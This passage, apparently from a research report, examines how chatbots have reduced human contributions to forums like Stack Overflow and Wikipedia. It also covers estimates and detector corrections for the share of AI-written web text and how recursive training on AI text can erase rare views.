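Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted Stack Overflow users by their activity on the site in the year before ChatGPT's release. After the release, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. Their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and a smaller share were accepted by the person who had asked the question. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers, but a larger share were accepted. Both groups were small, because about 95% of users had posted fewer than ten times and were in neither. The data ends in November 2023, so it covers only the start of the site's collapse.

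The loss also differs between subjects. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT's release, about 33% of questions were basic. Three years later the share was 6.7%, while the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%. Questions shifted from topics with many existing posts, such as loops, to rarer ones, such as the data-streaming tool Kafka, and the decline in basic questions was mostly in the topics with many posts. The patterns were similar across 30 programming languages.

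Han and colleagues conclude that difficult and uncommon knowledge "persists", but their figures are shares of a shrinking total. By KIberblick's count, Stack Overflow received about 109,000 questions in November 2022 and 4,166 in December 2025. If Python questions fell at the same rate as all questions on the site, the number of advanced Python questions fell by about 86%, even though their share more than tripled.

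The decline in forum questions harms models less than the totals suggest, because the questions that models can already answer are disappearing fastest. A corpus with 10,000 explanations of loops gains little from another. A new programming tool, however, has no such archive. Developers can train models on its manual and code, but the manual describes how the tool should work, not the problems that users report on forums. KIberblick describes it as an open question whether manuals and code can make up for the missing threads.

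### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost some readers, but the evidence about its editors is less clear. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year. Total visits still rose, because crawler traffic grew by more than human traffic fell. Most readers never edit, but editors start out as readers, so a long decline could leave Wikipedia with fewer new editors.

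The best evidence that chatbots are involved comes from comparing Wikipedia articles. Kim and colleagues cite research in which both page views and edits fell more on articles that overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answers. A general loss of interest in Wikipedia would not explain that difference. But because the research compares articles, it doesn't show how many editors Wikipedia has lost overall. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effect that Lyu and colleagues found on contributions as "bounded". Wikipedia also had trouble keeping contributors long before ChatGPT, and Halfaker and colleagues had documented a decline by 2013.

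AI can also help people edit Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues describe interviews in which experienced editors said they used it to contribute on subjects that were new to them. Newcomers did less well because other editors rejected their AI-assisted work when it broke the site's guidelines. On Stack Overflow too, AI made contributions easier to write without making them easier to get accepted.

### What a thread contains besides the answer

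People who ask a question on a public forum admit publicly that they don't know something. A programmer who writes "I have read the manual twice and still don't understand this" shows later readers that the manual is confusing. The replies may include a wrong answer, a correction, and an expert's admission of having been wrong. A model trained on these threads can learn how people disagree, what changes their minds, and when they say they don't know. A finished manual or encyclopedia article contains much less of this.

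The difference is greater on questions without a single correct answer. If the nurse asks a forum whether her hospital's staffing ratio is safe, one colleague may call it normal, another may call it dangerous, and a third may describe a death on a similar ward. Each has worked under such a ratio and can challenge what the others write. A chatbot may list the arguments on both sides, but no nurse has to defend them.

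Displacement could also change the balance of views in a corpus without anyone intending it. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research showing that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and that younger workers used it more. Suppose younger and older nurses write equally often on a forum, and 60% of the younger nurses' posts and 30% of the older nurses' posts criticise a staffing rule, so 45% of all posts are critical. If the younger nurses move 60% of their writing to chatbots, that share falls to about 39%, even though nobody has changed their mind or become afraid to speak.

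There is still little evidence for such a shift in opinion, because most of the research is about programming questions, and their disappearance from public forums doesn't remove political views.

### Whether chat logs can replace public questions

The questions still exist, but in AI companies' chat logs. For some purposes, these logs may be better training data than forum posts. People can ask a chatbot things they would never bother to post, and they often report what happened when they tried the answer. A reply such as "That didn't work", followed by a new error message, is useful evidence that the answer was wrong.

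However, chatbot logs often don't show whether a problem was solved, because a user who leaves the conversation may have fixed the program or given up. No third person joins in to point out that both the user and the chatbot have misunderstood the problem. The model also writes much of the text, so a company that trains on whole conversations trains its next model partly on its current model's answers.

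Access to these conversations is also very unequal. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the data belongs to the companies that own the models. A company with many users can improve its model with their questions, which attracts more users, while competitors lose the public text they could have used instead. Anyone could download Stack Overflow's archive and train on it under an open licence, but university researchers and small developers have no similar right to ChatGPT's logs. Publishing the logs would raise serious privacy problems, because people tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their families.

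People may also say different things to a chatbot than to other people. Ibrahim and Zaki discuss two theories. One is that a chatbot is easier to confide in because it does not judge. The other is that people go to forums for recognition from others with the same experience, which a machine can't provide. In research they cite, people found the same supportive message less helpful once they knew that AI had written it. Ibrahim and Zaki tried to test the two theories by comparing support communities with informational ones, but the groups had been diverging for years, so they could draw no reliable conclusion about ChatGPT.

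If the first theory is right, people ask chatbots some questions that are more candid than anything they would have posted. The nurse might tell a chatbot that she made a mistake with a patient's medicine because she was exhausted. If she keeps this off the forum because she fears losing her job, that is a chilling effect, and the chatbot has only given her somewhere else to write. But she has less reason to make her case to a chatbot than to other nurses. On the forum, she would have to explain why the rule is dangerous and answer colleagues who disagree. In a chat, she can ask for help writing a letter to her manager, and her reasons may never appear in the log.

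## How much of the web is now written by AI, and how its tone differs

While people have been taking their questions to private chatbots, AI-written pages have been accumulating on the public web and reducing the share of text written by humans. Recent estimates of AI's share range from 10% to 50%, mostly because researchers counted different things. But the results of two studies of the same archive also differ for English pages, and detector errors explain only part of that difference.

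### What each estimate counts

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl's archive. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial editing on 10% of English pages from July 2026, and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release.

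*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports 35%, but for websites new to the Internet Archive in mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, attributes about half of new English articles to AI. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classified whole sites and found that 20.9% of those sampled from Common Crawl in 2026 were mostly AI-written.

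| Source | What it counts | Language | Date | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text | All | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | About 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages | English | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | English | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
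| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites | English | Mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles | English | Early 2026 | Average of three | 50% |
| He, Ardi and colleagues | Whole sites | English | January to July 2026 | Binoculars | 20.9% |

Pew's two figures could easily both be right. A crawl collects old pages as well as new ones, so the share of all its pages that contain AI text is much lower than the share of new pages that do. For example, if 30% of the pages in a crawl are newer than ChatGPT and 35% of those contain AI text, the share for the whole crawl is 10.5%.

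The two 35% figures match partly by coincidence. Pew Research Center's figure covers pages published over more than three and a half years, while Dolezal and colleagues looked at sites that were new in a given month. Pew could date only 10% to 15% of the pages in each crawl, and warns that these are not a random subset. News stories and blog posts usually carry a date, which a plumber's home page probably lacks.

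Graphite's figure is the highest even though its test is stricter than Pew's. Graphite counts an article only if most of the text appears to come from AI, while Pew also counts human text that AI has substantially edited. Articles probably contain more AI text than other new pages because companies publish them cheaply to attract visitors from search engines. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that many articles now mix human and AI work, which makes the line between the two less clear than the chart suggests.

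Graphite also found that AI's share of new articles had stopped growing. The share reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, but it has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite suspects growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles did badly in search results. In contrast, Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

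These results are partly compatible. If half of new pages are AI text and older human pages gradually disappear, AI's share of the whole web will keep rising towards half. But the rise should slow as the share nears half, and instead it has sped up. This may be because AI text has spread to pages that Graphite leaves out, such as those of shops and small firms, or because site owners have used AI to rewrite old pages.

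### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI pages that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of AI pages, then

flagged share = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

The first term is the AI pages that the detector catches, and the second is the human pages that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives

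true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98% flags 12% of 10,000 pages, the true share of AI pages is (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1), or about 20.8%. Of the 1,200 flagged pages, about 1,042 are AI text and 158 are human. The detector misses another 1,042 AI pages, so the raw figure of 12% is far too low.

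The estimated share of AI text depends heavily on the detector's error rates. With a sensitivity of 75%, the same 12% would mean a true share of only 13.7%. False alarms matter most when AI text is rare. He, Ardi and colleagues imagine a web where 5% of sites are mostly AI-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if it catches every AI site, about one in six of the sites it flags are not mostly AI-written. Their own method wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to misclassify text that language models have memorised as AI-written.

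Visokay and colleagues extend the formula by estimating the error rates and the true share together. They measured false alarms on 30 crawls from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web. Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English pages in those crawls and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. The team had set the detector to flag only 1% of human text in standard tests, so correcting with the 1% figure would have left thousands of human pages in the AI count.

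As a check, the team ran Pangram's stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 flagged by the free detector, Open Pangram, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly mistakes. To measure how often the detector catches AI text, the team used collections of text known to come from AI. Their statistical model allows the false-alarm rate to vary with a page's language, length, type of web address and prominence, and allows accuracy to change once after 2021. It then weights the results to match the whole archive.

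The 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrow partly because the sample is so large. It includes uncertainty about the error rates, but only as far as the model's assumptions hold. The weakest assumption concerns pages without any English, which make up 37% of the total. Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of the non-English AI text in the test collection, and that text came from 2023-era models and covered few languages. If it catches twice that share on today's web, the estimate for these pages would fall from 17% to about 9%, and the overall estimate from about 24% to about 21%.

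The second detector, Binoculars, adds little. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and its estimated performance on ordinary web pages was hardly better than guessing. He, Ardi and colleagues got much better results from Binoculars by using only pages with enough continuous prose and combining 15 pages from each site, which reduced false alarms to 0.12% of human-written sites. They tested this partly on AI sites they had made themselves. They also warn that the free detector misses text from the newest models, so they treat 20.9% as a minimum.

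Most of the other estimates depend at least partly on Pangram's detectors. Graphite also used detectors from two other companies and got similar results from all three.

### Two answers for English pages

Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of English-only pages at 32.8%, more than three times Pew's 10%, although both used Common Crawl and Open Pangram and their samples were a month apart. Pew did not correct for detector errors, but doing so would close little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues calculated that the detector catches 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text, and it wrongly flagged roughly 1% of pages in Pew's early samples. Correcting for both error rates raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. To reach 32.8%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages.

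The studies also include different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the captures in the archive. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, adding them back in the same proportion would lower 32.8% only to about 19%. The rest of the gap may come from how the detector was used. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English-language pages in one study and about 1% in the other, so the teams must have set it differently or given it different parts of each page. Pew chose its setting to match a commercial Pangram detector, which gave similar totals on 62,370 pages.

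The true level for English pages is therefore uncertain, but the two studies show largely the same pattern. In both, AI text is about twice as common on .com pages as on .org pages (9.4% against 4.6% in Pew's data for early 2026, and 29.5% against 14.6% in the other study), and much less common on the .edu and .gov pages of American universities and government bodies.

### Where AI text gathers

Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The top tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in that tier and 27.5% of pages in the lowest. The gap hardly changed when the team adjusted for language, page length and type of web address.

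The two lowest tiers contain 99% of all sites, 70.5% of pages and about four-fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. Their sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Small newspapers may follow the same pattern. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly at small local outlets.

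A developer could therefore halve the share of AI text in a new corpus by taking pages only from the most linked-to sites, but this would also remove most of the human writing. By these estimates, at least 72.5% of the pages in the two lowest tiers contain no AI text, so those tiers hold about two-thirds of all human-written pages. The filter would exclude a nursing forum with few inbound links along with the AI-written pages about staffing. Common Crawl already favours well-linked sites when it chooses what to fetch, and developers who give extra weight to prominent sources add to that preference.

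On little-known sites, AI text is probably more commercial than human text. He, Ardi and colleagues found that sites written mostly by AI are more likely than others to sell goods and services, and less likely to be personal. If so, leaving obscure sites out of training data to avoid AI text would remove many personal blogs and amateur histories along with the advertisements. Screening sites individually would keep more of these blogs and histories, as long as the detector rarely misclassified human writing as AI.

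Ordinary quality filters can't replace such screening. He, Ardi and colleagues applied the rules used to remove repetitive or badly formed text from Dolma, a training corpus. A fifth of the remaining sites were still mostly AI-written. AI text is usually fluent and well punctuated, so rules designed to catch broken sentences are unlikely to reject it.

These percentages don't measure m, the AI share of a corpus in the formula from the first section, because they count pages or sites and models train on words. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30.2% of long pages and 15.2% of short ones, which suggests that the share is higher by words than by pages, although a page counts in full even if AI only edited it. Many corpora also include crawls from before ChatGPT alongside recent ones, which lowers m because the older crawls contain almost no AI text. Two developers who use the same archive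 could therefore have very different values of m.

### Happier and more alike

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about AI text on the web. Using 33 monthly samples from between August 2022 and May 2025, they checked whether the measure for each belief correlated with the share of text that AI had written or helped to write. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

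| As AI text increases | Correlation with AI share | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Pages become more alike in meaning | 0.47 | Yes |
| More pages have a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| More factual claims are false | −0.19 | No |
| Pages link more to other sites (the common belief is that they link less) | −0.12 | No |
| Text becomes longer and emptier | −0.02 | No |
| Writing styles become more alike | 0.24 | No |

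To compare meaning, the team turned each text into a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were. Both groups scored below 0.1 on a scale where identical texts score 1, since two random web pages usually have little in common. The difference in tone was much larger. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI pages averaged 0.70 for positivity, compared with 0.34 for human pages.

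These results don't show that AI makes the same person write more cheerfully. If sites that use AI text more often sell things, their pages would be more positive and more alike whoever wrote them. The correlations are also hard to interpret because AI text increased throughout the period, so anything else that changed steadily over those years would correlate with it.

Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing, but their measure can't separate opinion from subject. It would count two pages about a hospital's staffing rule as close in meaning even if they took opposite sides. The tone result is more relevant to dissent, because complaints and warnings are usually negative. If AI pages about hospitals are as positive as AI pages in general, they probably contain few warnings like the nurse's, and the share of AI text that expresses her view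 (g in the formula) would be low.

The four negative results are also weaker than they look. With only 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on style. It measured style by how many three-character sequences two texts shared, which may not detect habits that readers notice. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as common on newer pages as in 2023, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" was almost three times as common. Some habits are therefore spreading, even if writing as a whole has not become uniform.

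Fifty people checked claims that a language model had extracted from the pages, and the error rate did not rise with the amount of AI text. This finding is more surprising, because 75.1% of the Americans in the team's survey thought AI was making them encounter more false information. People may notice errors in AI text more, or see more AI text on social media, which the study did not cover.

An experiment on the petition site Change.org gives better evidence that AI itself makes writing more alike. In 2023 the site gave writers in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafted a petition from a short description, and Australians received it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses this delay for a difference-in-differences comparison like the one in the Unsplash study, and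 estimates that AI wrote more than half of the petitions from people who had the tool.

Access to the tool made petitions 49% longer and 23% more similar to one another, even though each petition used a more varied vocabulary. Before the tool, the most common verbs in titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterward, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. A demand to establish a policy sounds milder than a demand to stop one, though the change in verbs doesn't prove that people were asking for less.

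Independent raters judged the petitions to be better written, but they were no more likely to attract a comment or ten signatures. Everyone with the tool used the same model and the same hidden instructions, so writers who choose among several chatbots may produce more variety.

### Whose posts AI writes

Pangram also collected data on what people see on social media, from users of its browser extension who agreed to share their scan results. The scans covered about a million posts on five platforms between April and June 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share of posts that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated.

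| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Pangram concluded that people readily let AI write for them in professional settings under their real names, and do so less on casual or anonymous sites, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. The contrast between LinkedIn and Reddit fits this explanation, but there are others. LinkedIn had offered a built-in AI writing tool for years, while Reddit's moderators mostly oppose AI posts and the company deletes spam. Many Substack authors also write under their own names, yet they used AI less than most. The data come from people who installed an AI detector and probably avoid AI posts, so Pangram's chief executive thinks the true shares are higher.

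If the pattern holds, anonymous forums will become a more important source of human writing just as AI makes their users easier to identify. The nurse might let a chatbot write her LinkedIn post about a new job but type her Reddit complaint about staffing herself. Replies are especially valuable. The Decoder reports that people wrote 98% of the replies on Reddit, presumably including many of the corrections and disagreements that a finished article leaves out.

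### What AI help does to people's own opinions

People who use AI to express their own views may end up publishing something different from what they meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use a chatbot. Among those who used it to generate much of their text, the number of essays that took neither side was nearly 70% higher. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and 12 refused to let it write anything, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

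The study's second experiment avoids this problem. The team took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each, and asked three AI models to revise them. The students' own earlier revisions of these essays were small and went in different directions, whereas all three models made large changes in a similar direction, even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to fix the grammar removed the "perhaps" and added that the country could eventually enjoy the cars' advantages.

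AI editing roughly doubled emotional language in these essays, both positive and negative, so it does not always make text blander. The cheerful tone that Dolezal and colleagues found may come more from the kinds of pages people generate than from AI editing. The effect on the nurse's post would be hard to predict, but a chatbot could make her sound angrier while weakening her claim that patients are in danger.

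Writers could correct such changes, but many don't. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI model turned each answer into a paragraph. When asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, they changed it only 23% of the time, usually very slightly. Some paragraphs may already have been accurate, but people might also accept a sentence that is close enough to their view. Many such small compromises could shift the opinions expressed in a corpus without anyone noticing.

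AI drafts still show traces of the model's style after people edit them. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) compared AI drafts that people had revised with texts the same people had written alone. The revised drafts were closer in style to AI text than to the revisers' own writing. Each person's revised drafts also resembled other people's revised drafts more than what that person had written alone.

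Suggestions shown to people as they write can also influence what they think. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which biased writing assistants changed both the opinions people expressed and those they held afterwards. The paper's own explanation is that writers begin to judge and develop the suggestions instead of searching their memories for something to say. For example, a nurse who might have written about a particular patient could instead spend the post developing a suggested sentence about "balancing costs and care".

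AI editing can also remove the habits that people writing in a second language often carry over from their first. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for these habits in research abstracts and found them weaker in recent ones, and weaker still after a language model had rewritten the text. Because the experiment rewrote every abstract in full, it shows the most that AI editing might do and overstates its current effect. Scientists whose reviewers complain about awkward English may use AI specifically to remove these habits.

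The same change could matter more in a personal story. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of AI rewriting of personal narratives, warns that wording that seems to reflect a writer's own experience may have come from the model. It also suggests that people may start writing with AI editing in mind, and that models may learn to imitate signs of sincerity. A hesitant sentence in a nurse's account would then be weaker evidence that she had hesitated.

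## What repeated training on AI text does to rare views

Language models now write some of the pages that developers use to train later models. Those models write more pages in turn, so errors and omissions can build up from one generation to the next. Researchers call this model collapse, but they use the term for several problems. A model can become worse at its tasks in general, write less varied text, or stop expressing views that few people hold. One of these can happen without the others, and most experiments don't measure views.

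### How a rare view disappears

Chance alone can remove a rare view. Suppose one document in 1,000 expresses a view, and a developer draws a random sample of 2,000 documents. On average the sample contains two documents with the view, but the chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.001)^2000 ≈ 13.5%

Suppose a model learns this sample perfectly and then writes the whole next corpus. If the sample didn't contain the view, the model never writes it and no later model can recover it. If the view survived, there is a similar risk that the next draw will miss it. The chance that the view is gone rises to about 28% after two draws, 54% after five and 71% after ten.

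The view's average share across many chains of models stays the same, because by chance it becomes more common in some of them. But once the view disappears from a chain, it can't return, whereas any gain can later be reversed. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a chain must end with every document alike, and that each item's probability of being the one that remains equals its original share. A view found in one document per 1,000 therefore has a 99.9% probability of eventually disappearing.

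Fresh human text prevents a rare view from being lost permanently, provided that people still write it. If people write 200 of the 2,000 documents in every round, the view appears among those 200 in about 18% of rounds, so a lost view would return after five or six rounds on average.

Real corpora are also much larger. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a view found in one document per 1,000 would appear in about three million documents and would almost never disappear by chance. Sampling is mainly a risk for views that appear in only a handful of documents, such as three nurses' accounts of one hospital.

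Variety shrinks in a similar way when opinions lie on a scale, for example from strong opposition to strong support for a rule. Suppose each model fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to n opinions and generates n new ones for the next model. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies slightly closer to the sampled opinions than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

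expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) · old variance

With 100 opinions per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, so about 37% (0.99^100) is left after 100 generations. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any one chain still eventually shrinks to zero. The average stays constant only because the variance becomes very large in a few chains.

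### Replacing human text or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which is tiny by current standards. They gave the pretrained model further training on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue each 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

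Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose again when later models trained only on generated text, but it rose only slightly when the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every round. The text also deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation, so that choice probably caused some of the narrowing.

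Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most such experiments throw away the old data in each round. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on test stories kept rising when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new stories to all the earlier ones. Having more data doesn't explain this, because a fully synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly.

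A simpler kind of model, linear regression, shows why. If E is the first model's error, the error after n rounds is

- n · E when new data replaces old;
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E when new data joins the old.

After ten rounds, replacing the old data each time has multiplied the squared error by 10, while keeping it and adding the new data has multiplied the error by about 1.55. With accumulation, that factor never exceeds about 1.64. This is because round i's data makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error.

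This result is reassuring about general ability but less so about rare features. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on a growing collection of faces. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but apparently no longer included glasses. The language experiment is also limited because it used no human text; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories.

Accumulation fits the web much better than replacement does. A new AI-written page doesn't delete an old human one, Common Crawl still has its crawls from before ChatGPT, and people continue to write. However, some old pages disappear or become closed to crawlers, and developers train on only a selection from the archive.

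Old text also can't supply views on new subjects. An archive from 2019 contains nothing about a staffing rule introduced in 2026. If chatbots write nearly everything about that rule, training on the subject comes closer to the case where AI text replaces human text, even though the corpus as a whole keeps its human text. Le (2026) studied a related problem in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, using 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models became and the more often they gave outdated answers.

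Theorists disagree about the effects of mixing real and synthetic data, partly because they define collapse differently. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares models trained on a mixture with models trained only on real data, and finds that the harm generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit. Both results can be right, because a model can be permanently somewhat worse without getting steadily worse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the human share falls towards zero. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

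### How much human text is enough

Le measured how many rare words, defined as those outside the 1,000 most common, survive with different amounts of human text. The main experiment used very simple models that predict each word from the two before it, trained on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The table shows the results after twelve generations.

| Makeup of each new corpus | Rare words left in the corpus | Perplexity on human text |
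|---|---|---|
| Only model text | 20% | 7.7 times the original |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

A calculation based only on chance, like the one for 2,000 documents, predicted the survival of rare words in the first four rows to within three percentage points. The last row has to be 100% because the original text never leaves the corpus, so it doesn't show that the model would still use those words.

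The pretrained model OPT-125m lost less. After ten generations of training only on its own output, it kept 59% of the rare words, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Each generation restarted from the same pretrained weights, and Le suggests that these weights resupplied the missing words. Pretrained weights can't resupply a view that nobody had expressed before the original training.

The web also contains text from many models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the same amount of data among one, two, four or 16 models, which then trained on their combined output. A single model did best over the first few rounds, but four models had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. Competition between developers may therefore slow the decline in models' general ability, though perplexity doesn't measure whether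 rare views survived.

Words are only a rough guide to views. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) measured views more directly by tracking political opinion through 20 generations of models with one to two billion parameters. Each generation trained on a sample from a growing pool of human and AI posts. In one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a model wrote one-sixteenth of the newly added posts. The losses grew as the AI share rose to about half, then levelled off.

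The political test used tweets by US senators. Over the generations, the shares of extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing tweets fell, the share of neutral tweets grew, and the shares of moderate left and right tweets stayed roughly the same. Most of the generated tweets were still about politics, so neutral opinions seem to have replaced extreme ones. Another language model judged how political each tweet was and in which direction. An extreme view also isn't always a rare one. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that repeated training can change the balance of opinion.

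Chance would not consistently favour neutral tweets, so the models probably had a tendency of their own. Such a tendency matters even in a huge corpus. In the formula from the first section, c is a view's share of human text and m is the AI share of the corpus. If both stay constant and models express the view k times as often as their training data does, then

new share = (1 − m) · c + m · k · (old share)

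and the view's share settles at c · (1 − m) / (1 − m · k). If people express the view in 1% of their text, half the corpus is AI text, and models express the view half as often as they should, its share settles at 0.67%. If AI text makes up 90% of the corpus, the share falls to 0.18%. Fresh human text keeps the view alive in both cases but doesn't restore its original share.

### Filters can help or harm

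Developers rarely train on raw model output. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they typically remove near-duplicates, discard text to which a reference model assigns low probability, and keep text that another model scores highly. Such filters can improve a model if they reliably separate good text from bad. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds, in a simple mathematical setting, that the benefit depends on how biased and how selective the filter is.

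Filtering for likely text can remove nearly all rare content. In Le's experiment on Darwin, keeping the generated text that scored as most likely against a reference left only 2% of the rare words, compared with 20% when Le kept a random half. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56% of them, but the model still got worse overall, with perplexity rising to 12.3 times its original level, higher than with no filter.

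A narrow filter can also undo the protection gained by accumulating data. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider institutions such as hospitals, which can check synthetic records only against their own. A hospital with few elderly patients might reject accurate records of diseases that mainly affect the old. Qiao and colleagues prove that if a filter always favours examples close to one target, variety shrinks towards zero even when no data is thrown away. The proof relies on a Gaussian model, and no real developer filters everything towards a single point, but a judge that always favours one kind of answer would also tend to reduce variety.

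*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) suggests one remedy, alternating between judges with conflicting preferences. In the nurse's case, a developer might alternate between judges who prefer hospital managers' arguments and judges who prefer nurses'. This could preserve both main positions, but a view that neither group liked could still disappear.

### Why better models can still lose minority views

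Leading developers, including OpenAI, deliberately train on synthetic data, and their models have kept improving. Much of this data is based on human writing. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a model to rephrase web pages or write textbooks based on them. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, a method that also turns web documents into training material, and tests it on mathematics.

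This record is strong evidence that AI text in a corpus doesn't inevitably make models less capable, but it is weak evidence about minority views. A developer can check a solution to a mathematics problem or run a program to see if it works, and each check adds information that the model may have lacked. The developer has no similar way to detect that the model has stopped expressing a nurse's criticism of one hospital.

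The loss would hardly show in general test scores either. Suppose one token in 1,000 of a test text belongs to a rare view, and a new model assigns each of those tokens one-seventh of the probability that the old model did. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises only from 20 to 20.04. A tiny improvement on the other 999 tokens would offset that increase.

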